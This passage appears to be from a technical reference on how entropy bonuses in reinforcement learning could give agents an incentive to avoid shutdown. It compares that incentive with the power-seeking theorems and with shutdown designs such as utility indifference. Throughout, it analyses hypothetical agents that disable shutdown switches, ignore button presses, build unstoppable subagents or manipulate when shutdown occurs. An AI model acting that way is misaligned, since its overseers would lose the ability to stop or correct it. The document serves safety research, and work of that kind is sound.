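DeepSeek used a KL weight of 0.001 for both R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Their training objective contains no entropy term. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of smaller models, used GRPO with a lower KL weight of 0.0001.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL term. It argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so holding it back makes little sense. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites another large-scale recipe that succeeded without a KL term. It adds that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward.

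Developers have been less willing to give up on entropy, because it tends to collapse during training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that without intervention, entropy falls sharply early on and performance then levels off. It fits the relationship between the two with the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this account, a model exchanges entropy for performance, and once H reaches zero it can't get past b − a. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives a reason for caution. One training method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger of two models still solved 71% of a set of maths problems at the end.

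Adding an entropy term, the obvious remedy for collapse, works poorly in language models. Huang and colleagues explain that it moves probability from sensible tokens to the enormous number of meaningless ones. If it shifts a share ε of the probability at each step, the chance that a response of T tokens contains no meaningless token is (1 − ε)^T. By this report's calculation, with ε at 0.0001, that chance is 95% for 512 tokens but 44% for 8,192.

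Their experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters followed this pattern. On maths problems, small entropy weights helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight they tried hurt performance when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. On a number puzzle with a limit of 512 tokens, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64% to almost zero. Developers who want a competent model therefore have to keep the weight small, especially for long responses. A small weight limits the size of a possible survival incentive but doesn't rule it out. Even at a weight of 0.0001, the bonus in the earlier example would add up to 1.3 over 65,536 tokens.

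Many recipes control entropy without rewarding it. PPO and GRPO "clip" updates, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. *DAPO* notes that with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability and keeps entropy higher. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same change in a longer training run. *The Entropy Mechanism* instead targets the tokens most responsible for entropy collapse, either excluding them from updates (Clip-Cov) or applying a KL penalty only to them (KL-Cov). Clipping changes how the model learns from task reward and does not add to the value of continuing.

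Other developers have brought the entropy term back but apply it more selectively. Huang and colleagues apply it only to the most plausible tokens at each step, with a weight of 0.001. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also restricts it to a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the weight automatically. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues set a target below the model's initial entropy, then raise the weight when entropy is below the target and lower it when entropy is above. They apply the term only to questions the model often gets wrong. The weight therefore need not approach zero by the end of training, so the term could satisfy premise 3. It still fails premise 1 because it is an entropy cost, averaged over the response.

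Researchers do not agree on whether these terms are necessary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results both with and without an entropy term. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) treats findings in this area that rest mainly on recent preprints as emerging observations, not as settled.

These recipes also don't show what every major laboratory does. *DAPO* complained in March 2025 that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report concealed key details of training. DeepSeek's paper and its supplement now give the KL weight and explain where the term goes, but *DAPO* found no comparable account for o1. Outsiders therefore can't settle premise 1 for a model whose developer keeps its training code private.

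### Response length

If entropy terms gave language models a reason to continue, responses should get longer as the weight on those terms increases. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO with several entropy weights. As the weight increased, responses got longer on both competition and school-level problems, while accuracy rose on the competition problems and fell on the school-level ones. But at the largest weight, 0.1, length rose sharply and accuracy dropped on both.

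But the entropy term in that experiment was a penalty, so the model gained nothing from it by writing more. A more likely explanation is that a more random model fails to stop. By this reference's calculation, a model that chose uniformly among 150,000 tokens would hit a limit of 8,192 tokens in about 95% of its responses, because it would so rarely pick the end-of-sequence token. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that an entropy term can push a model to a uniform distribution. Even a small weight on the term can make training unstable. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy exploded after 40 steps with a weight of 0.005, but not with 0.001.

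Smaller increases in entropy may lengthen responses by changing what the model writes. *DLER* (2025) finds that tokens that open a new step of reasoning often have high entropy, and that responses with more of these tokens tend to be longer. This would fit the results for KL-Cov in *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did, while responses grew steadily longer and test scores improved. To isolate a survival incentive, an experimenter would have to train the same model twice, once with entropy in the reward and once with it in the loss, as Yu and colleagues did with robots.

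Responses also grow longer for reasons unrelated to a regularizer. R1-Zero wrote increasingly long responses during training, although its reward depended only on correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model learning to check and revise its work.

How a training method averages the loss can also make responses longer. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses. If a wrong answer receives a penalty of 1, each token receives 1/1,000 of it in a 1,000-token response but 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token response. Training therefore does less to discourage the repetition and gibberish common in very long responses. *DAPO* found that this caused an unhealthy rise in entropy and length, and fixed the problem by giving every token in the batch equal weight.

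In RLHF, the reward itself can favor longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) identified reward models as the main cause of longer outputs, because they learn a preference for length from human ratings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

A model's responses can also reach the maximum length because training has broken down. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps while responses grew to the maximum length. By then nearly every response had failed, so the rewards barely differed and the model had little to learn from. The run used Clip-Cov, which doesn't reward entropy.

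Some developers now penalize long responses directly. In *DAPO*, the penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, or about 0.00024 per extra token by this reference's calculation. That would only just offset the 0.0002 per token from the summed entropy bonus in the earlier example. *Magistral* (2025) uses a similar penalty with a maximum of 0.1.

### Ending a response and being shut down

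A model that avoids the end-of-sequence token writes longer responses, which is different from resisting shutdown. The model chooses that token itself as part of the task, and the operators then give the same model another prompt. A shutdown is the operators' choice and may prevent any further use of the model. In a conversation about shutdown, the model can agree or refuse at any length, so a reward for extra tokens doesn't favor refusing over agreeing at the same length.

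The difference narrows when an episode is a long agentic task, in which the model spends hours writing code, running it and reading the results. An operator could interrupt such a task halfway through, and a model with access to the right files might be able to prevent this. If doing so let the model write another 200,000 tokens in the same episode, then with the figures used earlier, a summed entropy bonus would add 40 to the value of preventing the interruption, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. A summed KL penalty would subtract 10, and either term would add nothing if it were in the loss. These are this reference's own calculations. The recipes above train mainly on single responses, so they provide no direct evidence about such episodes.

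In long tasks, how the training code scores an interrupted run could matter more than either regularizer. *DAPO* describes a common default of penalizing responses that are cut off at the length limit. If a developer carried this over to agentic tasks and the code treated an operator's interruption as a cut-off, the model would have a reason to avoid interruption even without an entropy bonus. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update would remove the penalty for interrupted runs. *DAPO* reports that the model's score on a maths competition rose from 30 to 36 when this was tried.

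## How the effect differs from the power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal argument that AI systems would avoid shutdown does not involve entropy bonuses. Two papers on power-seeking prove that in many environments, most reward functions give an agent a reason to keep running, because it can bring about more outcomes if it does. An entropy bonus also favors keeping options open, but it is not a special case of these theorems. The theorems count the outcomes an agent could reach, while the bonus depends on how many ways the agent could act, and the two counts can favor opposite choices.

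### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends only on the agent's current state. From a given starting state, each policy produces a visit distribution, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The set of these distributions represents the agent's options. If the agent starts in a state that leads only to itself, every policy produces the same distribution, so the agent has one option. Turner and colleagues call this a terminal state, but the agent keeps collecting the state's reward, so it is an absorbing state in the sense used here.

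They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the state under the best policy for a reward function R, and the expectation is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

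This measure depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being off, then the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that hold for any distribution, by considering every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever rewards one starts with, the claim is true under at least as many of these reassignments as it is false.

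The proof relies on a symmetry. If a reward function makes the off state the best place to end up, swapping the off state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay forever makes the other state better. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the permutations that favor the off state cannot outnumber those that favor avoiding it.

Turner and colleagues prove one version of the theorem for every discount factor γ, but it requires a strict symmetry in the environment. The visit distributions available after one action must include a copy of those available after another, with some states relabelled, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states involved. A second version covers many more environments but applies only to agents that maximize average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. It implies that, for most reward functions,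 such an agent will not settle in a given state if it could settle in another. Since an agent cannot leave the off state, it tends to avoid entering it. The discount factor matters because an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so options beyond that state do not affect its choice.

An action that leads to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔. With independent random rewards, the route to the state with less power is optimal two times out of three, because the other route is usually a detour.

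Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They start from any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let f(A|θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome from a set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the parameter turns every preference for A into a preference for B. If n permutations do this without ever producing the same parameter twice, then among all permutations of any θ,

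number with f(B) > f(A) ≥ n × number with f(B) < f(A)

Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations make B at least as likely as A. With three lasting alternatives to being off, n is 3, so the share is at least 75%, whereas the original theorems guaranteed only half.

The result also holds for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, because being shut off is no more likely to be the worst of four outcomes than the best. Reversing the sign of an entropy bonus, by contrast, would give the agent a reason to stop instead of a reason to continue.

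### Boltzmann-rational agents

Turner and Tadepalli also cover Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's expected utility and T is a temperature. This is the formula for the soft-optimal policy with u in place of Q.

Their example is Pac-Man, who can die by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. At a temperature of 1, the agent survives at least 99.3% of the time under four of the assignments, and 0.7% of the time under the two that make death the best outcome. It therefore favors survival under two-thirds of the assignments, the same share as an agent that always picks the best outcome.

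This result does not cover entropy bonuses. The Boltzmann-rational agent acts randomly but gets no reward for doing so, and its utilities include only what the designer assigned to the outcomes. It also treats each outcome as one option, no matter how many ways there are to bring it about. In the switch example with R = 0, both outcomes have a utility of zero, so this agent would disable the switch half the time. The soft-optimal agent almost always disables it, because its Q values include future entropy.

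Turner and Tadepalli make a related distinction between choosing actions at random and choosing outcomes at random. They note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. They also consider a hypothetical version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which the player dies unless its first action is to climb down a ladder. If a procedure is retargetable over the five possible first actions, it tends to pick one of the other four, and the player dies. A procedure that is retargetable over later outcomes tends to pick climbing down, because that leads to far more outcomes.

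An entropy cost and an entropy bonus would differ in the same way here. With no task reward, an agent with an entropy cost would choose evenly among the five actions and die 80% of the time. An agent with an entropy bonus would climb down at the first step instead of choosing randomly, provided that surviving allowed it enough random choices later. The bonus therefore affects the first action as a preference over outcomes might, although it adds up the randomness of actions.

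A large enough bonus can also stop an agent from being retargetable towards shutdown. In the switch example, suppose one outcome is worth 2 in task reward and the other 0. At a temperature of 0.01, the agent chooses whichever outcome is worth 2. At 0.02, by this reference's calculation, the log-odds of disabling the switch are 37.2 if accepting shutdown is worth 2 and 237.2 if disabling the switch is. The agent disables the switch either way, so swapping the rewards no longer changes its choice. To get the agent to accept shutdown, the designer would have to raise the reward for shutdown or reduce the bonus.

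### Instrumental and direct incentives

In the theorems, the agent's incentive to keep running is instrumental, because it usually can't reach the outcome it wants if it is shut down. An entropy bonus is itself part of what the agent maximizes, so the agent would have a reason to keep running even if no later outcome were worth anything.

| | Power-seeking theorems | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
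| What favors continuing | More outcomes lie beyond shutdown | Random choices earn reward while the agent runs |
| Which agents | Most permutations of any reward function | An agent with the bonus added to its own reward |
| Environment | Symmetry between the outcomes on each side | More entropy available when on than when off |
| Discount factor | Any, with strict symmetry; otherwise γ = 1 | Any above 0, with a larger effect as it rises |
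| Size | Not specified | αγ ln n/(1 − γ) for n equally good actions |

The power-seeking theorems do not show how strong an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown is, because they rank policies without measuring the difference between them. A reward function counts as favoring survival even if the agent would lose only a millionth of a point by shutting down. The theorems therefore cannot show how large a reward for shutdown would offset the incentive, as the log-odds formula can for an entropy bonus. But the formula requires a known temperature and discount factor, while the theorems apply even if nobody knows the agent's reward function.

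The remedies differ too. A designer can drop the bonus or replace it with an entropy cost, but no comparable change would remove the instrumental incentive, which comes from the structure of the environment and from having a goal at all. The designer would instead have to choose a reward function that favors shutdown when the operators want it, and Turner and colleagues warn that such a function may be hard to specify.

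### Three small cases

The following small environments show where the two arguments lead to the same conclusion. In each, the agent either accepts shutdown or disables the switch. For the theorems, every state where the agent could stay forever gets an independent random reward from the same distribution, and the agent maximizes its average reward. For the entropy bonus, the task reward is zero everywhere. The calculations are original to this reference.

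In the first case, an agent that disables the switch chooses one of three states and stays there with a single available action. Off is then one of four possible outcomes. It has the highest reward in a quarter of the reward functions, so the other three-quarters favor disabling the switch. With an entropy bonus and no discounting, the choice among three states is worth α ln 3. The odds of disabling the switch are therefore 3 to 1, which is again 75%. (With γ = 0.99, the figure is 74.8%, because the choice comes one step later.)

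In the power-seeking theorems, 75% is the share of agents that disable the switch, in a population where agents have different rewards and each one makes almost the same choice every time. With an entropy bonus, a single agent disables the switch 75% of the time, and a shutdown reward of 1.1 times the temperature would lower that to 50%.

The second case is the original switch example with R = 0. The four actions available after disabling the switch are interchangeable, so every policy produces the same visit distribution. Under the theorems, each side therefore has one outcome and is favored by half of the reward functions. With an entropy bonus, the log-odds of disabling the switch are still 137.2.

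Those log-odds correspond to odds of 4⁹⁹ to 1. Each additional step multiplies the number of possible action sequences by four, and discounting at 0.99 has the same effect as counting the sequences of 99 steps. The number of outcomes affects the bonus much less. If disabling the switch led to a choice among a thousand lasting states, each with a single action, 99.9% of reward functions would favor disabling it, but the log-odds from the entropy bonus would be only 6.9.

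In the third case, the off state has sixteen dummy actions. Under the theorems, these actions make no difference because they all lead to the same state, so the split stays at 50%. With an entropy bonus, being off is worth twice as much as running, so the agent almost always accepts shutdown.

| Case | Share of random reward functions that favor disabling | Probability of disabling with an entropy bonus |
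|---|---|---|
| Three lasting states, one action in each | 75% | 75% |
| One lasting state with four actions | 50% | Almost 100% |
| One lasting state with four actions, off with sixteen | 50% | Almost 0% |

The arguments can even contradict each other. If the off state in the first case had two dummy actions, the outcome count would still favor disabling the switch by 3 to 1. But the entropy bonus would make being off worth 68.6α, compared with 1.1α for the choice among the three states, so the agent would almost always accept shutdown.

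### Outcomes and paths

A standard result about random numbers explains why the counts agree in the first case and not in the others. Suppose an environment has no chance events or discounting, and every run has the same fixed length. Suppose also that, instead of an entropy bonus, each complete sequence of actions gets an extra random reward, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution with scale α (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right). An ordinary agent then takes the sequence with the highest total reward. Across random draws, it takes each sequence with the same probability as a soft-optimal agent with temperature α, and its average total reward equals the soft value plus a constant.

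Soft value is therefore close to what Turner and colleagues measure, since both are averages of the best an agent could do under random rewards. They differ in what the random rewards are assigned to. In the theorems, two action sequences that pass through the same states at the same times earn the same reward, so they count as one. With an entropy bonus, each sequence counts separately. In the first case, exactly one sequence leads to each outcome, so counting outcomes gives the same result as counting sequences.

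*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which the agent could reach the same outcome in different ways and cares only about the outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which it may also care about which act it chose. Gallow considers grand worlds more realistic and notes that Turner and colleagues assume small ones. If random desires could attach to every sequence of actions, we would be counting paths instead of outcomes. The four interchangeable actions in the second case would no longer be interchangeable, and nearly all desires would favor disabling the switch.

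An actual agent's training code shows whether a regularizer rewards each random action. For an agent without such a regularizer, it is an open question whether its goals include how it reaches an outcome.

### Do random rewards represent trained agents?

The most common objection to the theorems is that nobody chooses a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues anticipate this, acknowledging that designers try to specify good rewards and that some permutations are more likely in practice than others. So even if most permutations of a reward function favor avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that a particular system is likely to avoid it.

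In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reply by counting only goals that fit an agent's training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal chosen at random from all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's training. In one experiment, the agent ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

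If the agent faces a shutdown decision in a state it never visited in training, the symmetry argument works as before, because swapping the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. When the discount factor is high enough and the agent could keep returning to any of n states after avoiding shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The proof also requires that the agent be unable to reach any training state from the new one, which Krakovna and Kramar describe as a significant change of circumstances. They list this and the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions.

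The theorems also assume that no reward is negative, which favors continuing to run, in part as an entropy bonus does. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward once but can collect a running state's reward repeatedly. With one running state, γ = 0.99, and independent rewards between 0 and 1, continuing is worth 100 times the running state's reward. By this report's calculation, 99.5% of reward functions then favor continuing, although the theorem guarantees only half. With rewards between −1 and 0, 99.5% would favor shutdown. Most of this preference for continuing therefore comes from the sign of the reward per step, as the effect of reward inflation does, and not from the number of outcomes.

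The objection about random rewards doesn't apply to the entropy argument, because engineers add the bonus deliberately, with a known weight, and nobody has to guess which reward functions are likely. A related objection applies to both the theorems and the entropy argument. Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. On this view, which Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote, reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caution for the theorems and says that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question. A trained policy may likewise differ from a soft-optimal one, because an agent that received an entropy bonus in training need not seek entropy elsewhere.

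### Philosophical critiques

Gallow tests instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent with unknown desires and assigns an independent random value to each way the world could turn out. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. In many simple decisions, it is also more likely to preserve its current desires.

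The bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. In his counterexample, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Since only roulette leads to further choices, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play it than to take the safe option.

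This objection carries over to entropy bonuses. With no task reward, no discounting and no choices after the safe option, a soft-optimal agent would play roulette 78% of the time at each turn and die in about 37% of games, by this reference's calculation. But if the safe option led to a state with four free actions at every step and γ were 0.99, the agent would take it almost every time, with log-odds of about 24 in its favor. So an entropy bonus produces a survival incentive only when surviving leads to most of the available future randomness.

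Gallow also separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that an agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. The entropy argument already allows for this through R, the task reward the agent gives up by disabling the switch. In a real system, the effort of disabling the switch and the chance of failing would also count against doing so.

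Critics have questioned how Gallow spreads probability over desires. Gallow replies that he picked the most natural distribution he could find, and he asks what distribution defenders of the convergence thesis would use instead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the thesis, concluding that it contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, since one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. An entropy bonus avoids this problem because one can calculate how much entropy each option allows without knowing what the task is for, at least when the task leaves the agent free to act randomly.

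Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics of the theorems but rejects how others use it. He objects in part that the theorems concern shutdown avoidance, whereas the argument for existential risk requires agents that would disempower humanity. This objection matters less here, because the question is only whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objects to the appeal to permutations. An agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Most rearrangements of these values would lead it to stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. He considers the permutations relevant only if slightly different training could easily have produced one of the other arrangements. The entropy argument avoids this objection because the bonus is part of the agent's actual objective in training.

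Thorstad's "Dreamland" example applies to both arguments. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Either adding Dreamland leads agents to enter it, which gives designers an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

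The second possibility doesn't avoid the problem with an entropy bonus, because the agent receives the bonus for varying its actions even if it doesn't care which states they lead to. A Dreamland of sixteen states would give the agent sixteen free choices at every step, which is worth as much as the sixteen dummy actions, so it would enter Dreamland rather than a running state with four choices. But dummy actions would have the same effect using only one state, and removing the bonus would be simpler than either. An agent in Dreamland is also still running, so the operators would have confined it but not shut it down.

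The philosophical debate also covers goal preservation, which matters for corrigibility because operators may want to change an agent as well as stop it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Whether or not that is right, an entropy bonus gives an agent much less reason to resist modification than to resist shutdown. If the operators give the agent a new task and let it continue, it loses entropy only if the new task leaves it less freedom to act at random.

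## How the effect interacts with utility indifference and related designs

Several proposed designs try to make an agent accept shutdown by balancing the value of stopping against the value of continuing. An entropy bonus adds to one of those values. In some of these designs, even a tiny bonus then determines what the agent does, while in others it has little effect.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues build their version from two utility functions. U_N scores outcomes for the agent's normal task, and U_S rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where a₁ is the agent's action before the press and f is a compensating term:

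f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part gives the agent what it would have expected from continuing to run, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to gain from U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press. The expected total is then the same with or without a press. In the deception example from the first section, an honest agent now expects 10 whatever the programmers do and a deceptive one expects 9, so the agent no longer gains from deception.

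The compensation depends only on what the agent did before the press, so it can't influence what the agent does afterwards. An agent that observes a press therefore maximizes U_S by shutting down. Before that, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues the normal task and believes nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't make even a small sacrifice to change the probability of a press.

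The compensation also has to change as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose from shutdown, so a fixed compensation no longer keeps it indifferent. In a run with many steps, the designer needs a separate compensating term for every history the agent might have had by the time of a possible shutdown.

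### Failures of indifference

Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose ignoring shutdown commands makes the software worth 0.01 more on the normal task, and U_S counts a loss of 1,000 if the machinery keeps running after the shutdown button is pressed. The compensating term cancels that loss and adds the extra 0.01, so the agent prefers the software that can't be stopped. It would build an incorrigible subagent for the same reason.

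The agent may also have a reason to "manage the news". In another of their examples, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation gives the agent the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck to make the programmers press it.

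Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyze a variant called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(shut down)]

R_N and R_S play the same roles as U_N and U_S. The "do" means the calculation sets the human's instruction from outside, whatever the agent has done to influence it. The agent therefore prepares for both instructions and has no reason to change which one it receives. It avoids building subagents that ignore shutdown, because they would do badly if the instruction is to shut down. In the coin example, the arm no longer filters out the tails, so building it and watching are each worth 5.

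Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt can guarantee good behavior only by assuming that an indifferent agent leaves the human "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better than letting the agent proceed.

### Compensation in task value and in soft value

In the switch example, the switch is pressed if the agent accepts shutdown and can't be pressed if the agent disables it, so the compensation replaces the reward R. Continuing earns no task reward, so a designer who calculates the compensation from task value alone would set it to zero. Both options then have the same task value, and the entropy bonus alone determines the choice, with log-odds of 137.2 in favor of disabling the switch. As with other ties, lowering the temperature doesn't reduce this preference.

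The designer could instead set the reward for shutdown to the soft value of continuing, 137.2α, which makes the log-odds of disabling the switch zero. This reward has to change whenever the temperature α does. If the designer calculates it at a temperature of 0.02 and leaves it at about 2.74, the log-odds stop being zero as soon as training moves to another temperature. The table gives this reference's own calculations of the log-odds.

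| Compensation for accepting shutdown | α = 0.04 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value only (0) | +137.2 | +137.2 | +137.2 |
| Soft value at the current temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft value at α = 0.02, then fixed (2.74) | +68.6 | 0 | −137.2 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the agent with the fixed payment seeks shutdown. Soares and colleagues consider an incentive to cause a button press potentially very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to get somebody to press it. The designer may have introduced annealing partly to weaken the survival incentive, but here it would create an incentive to seek shutdown.

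The agent's compensation may depend on how the programmer estimates the value of continuing. The easiest way is to read it from the learner's own value network. In SAC, that network estimates soft value, so the compensation would include the entropy bonus and roughly follow the temperature, with some delay while the network relearns. If the learner predicts task reward and entropy in separate networks, as in the method of Zhan and colleagues, the programmer has to choose what to include. Using only the task network would leave the whole survival incentive from the entropy bonus in place, even though it might seem the natural choice.

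Small errors also matter. If the designer sets the compensation 1% too low, the log-odds of disabling the switch are 1.4, so the agent disables it 80% of the time. If the compensation is 5% too low, the agent disables it 99.9% of the time. These percentages, also calculated for this reference, are the same at every temperature. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, object to utility indifference on similar grounds. They expect that training an AI to weigh normal goals and shutdown as precisely as the design requires would be considerably harder than training one that simply values shutdown.

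Even perfect compensation gives a weaker guarantee for a soft-optimal agent than for the agent in the theorem. It sets the log-odds of disabling the switch to zero, so the soft-optimal agent disables it half the time. A strict utility maximizer would leave the switch alone if disabling it lowered its utility at all, but a soft-optimal agent is reliably deterred only by losses that are large compared with the temperature. At a temperature of 0.02, a loss of 0.01 still leaves a 38% chance that it disables the switch, and the loss has to reach about 0.09 before the chance falls below 1%.

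Compensating the agent in soft value also gives it a reason to manage the news when no task reward is at stake. Suppose, for example, that the agent will have four free actions at every step forever if the coin lands heads, but only one if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 68.6α, and building the arm that presses the button after tails is worth 137.2α. By this reference's calculation, the log-odds of building the arm over watching are 68.6 at any temperature, although the agent has no goal that the arm serves.

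Unlike the original model, the switch example doesn't include the agent's decision whether to obey after somebody presses the button. The compensating term doesn't affect that decision because the agent receives it either way. Only U_S favors obeying. Carey and Everitt represent U_S as a penalty of k for failing to shut down. If the agent could ignore the press and keep collecting the entropy bonus, the log-odds of ignoring it would be 137.2 − k/α, again by this reference's calculation. With k = 2 and a temperature of 0.02, the agent would almost certainly ignore the press.

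Causal indifference needs the same large penalty, because the agent must also obey in the imagined world where it receives a shutdown instruction. It still prevents the agent from gaining by influencing the instruction only if the designer calculates the entropy bonus inside the agent's imagined worlds. If the training code instead adds the bonus to the actual run's rewards, as it normally would, the agent gains by making a shutdown instruction less likely.

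### Simpler remedies

A designer can avoid recalculating the compensation by changing how the learner counts entropy. The table below assumes the designer compensates the agent only for task value. The figures are this reference's own calculations, and none depends on the temperature.

| Treatment of entropy | Log-odds of disabling the switch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy bonus | +137.2 |
| Entropy bonus with its own discount factor of 0.9 | +12.5 |
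| Bonus centred on a running average of 0.94 | +44.1 |
| Bonus centred on a running average of 1.39 | 0 |
| Entropy cost | 0 |
| Bonus continues after shutdown, four dummy actions | 0 |
| Bonus continues after shutdown, sixteen dummy actions | −137.2 |

Shortening the horizon for entropy worked well when shutdown earned a reward, but it is not enough in a tie. At log-odds of 12.5, the agent still accepts shutdown only about once in 260,000 choices. Centring the bonus, as SACZero does, restores the balance only if the running average matches the entropy available after the agent has disabled the switch.

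Letting the bonus continue after shutdown has an advantage over a separate reward because the same temperature multiplies the bonus whether the agent shuts down or continues, so annealing can't disturb the balance. But the dummy actions have no consequences, so the agent can always spread its probability evenly over them, while a working agent usually has to concentrate on a few good actions. If the agent's work after disabling the switch required a 70–10–10–10 percent probability split, four dummy actions would make shutdown more attractive than continuing, and the log-odds of disabling the switch would be −44.1.

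Using entropy only as a cost, as in SACLite, is the most reliable of these remedies because it leaves no entropy reward to balance, so the designer can calculate the compensation from task value, as the original proposal assumes. However, it loses the help with exploration that Choe and Kim got from a short-horizon bonus. None of these remedies fixes utility indifference's existing failures, such as the agent neglecting its shutdown mechanism.

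### Preferences between runs of the same length

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach, which Thornley proposed. The designer trains the agent to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), instead of compensating it for a shorter run. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two of different lengths.

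"Preference" refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST therefore picks the length of its run at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

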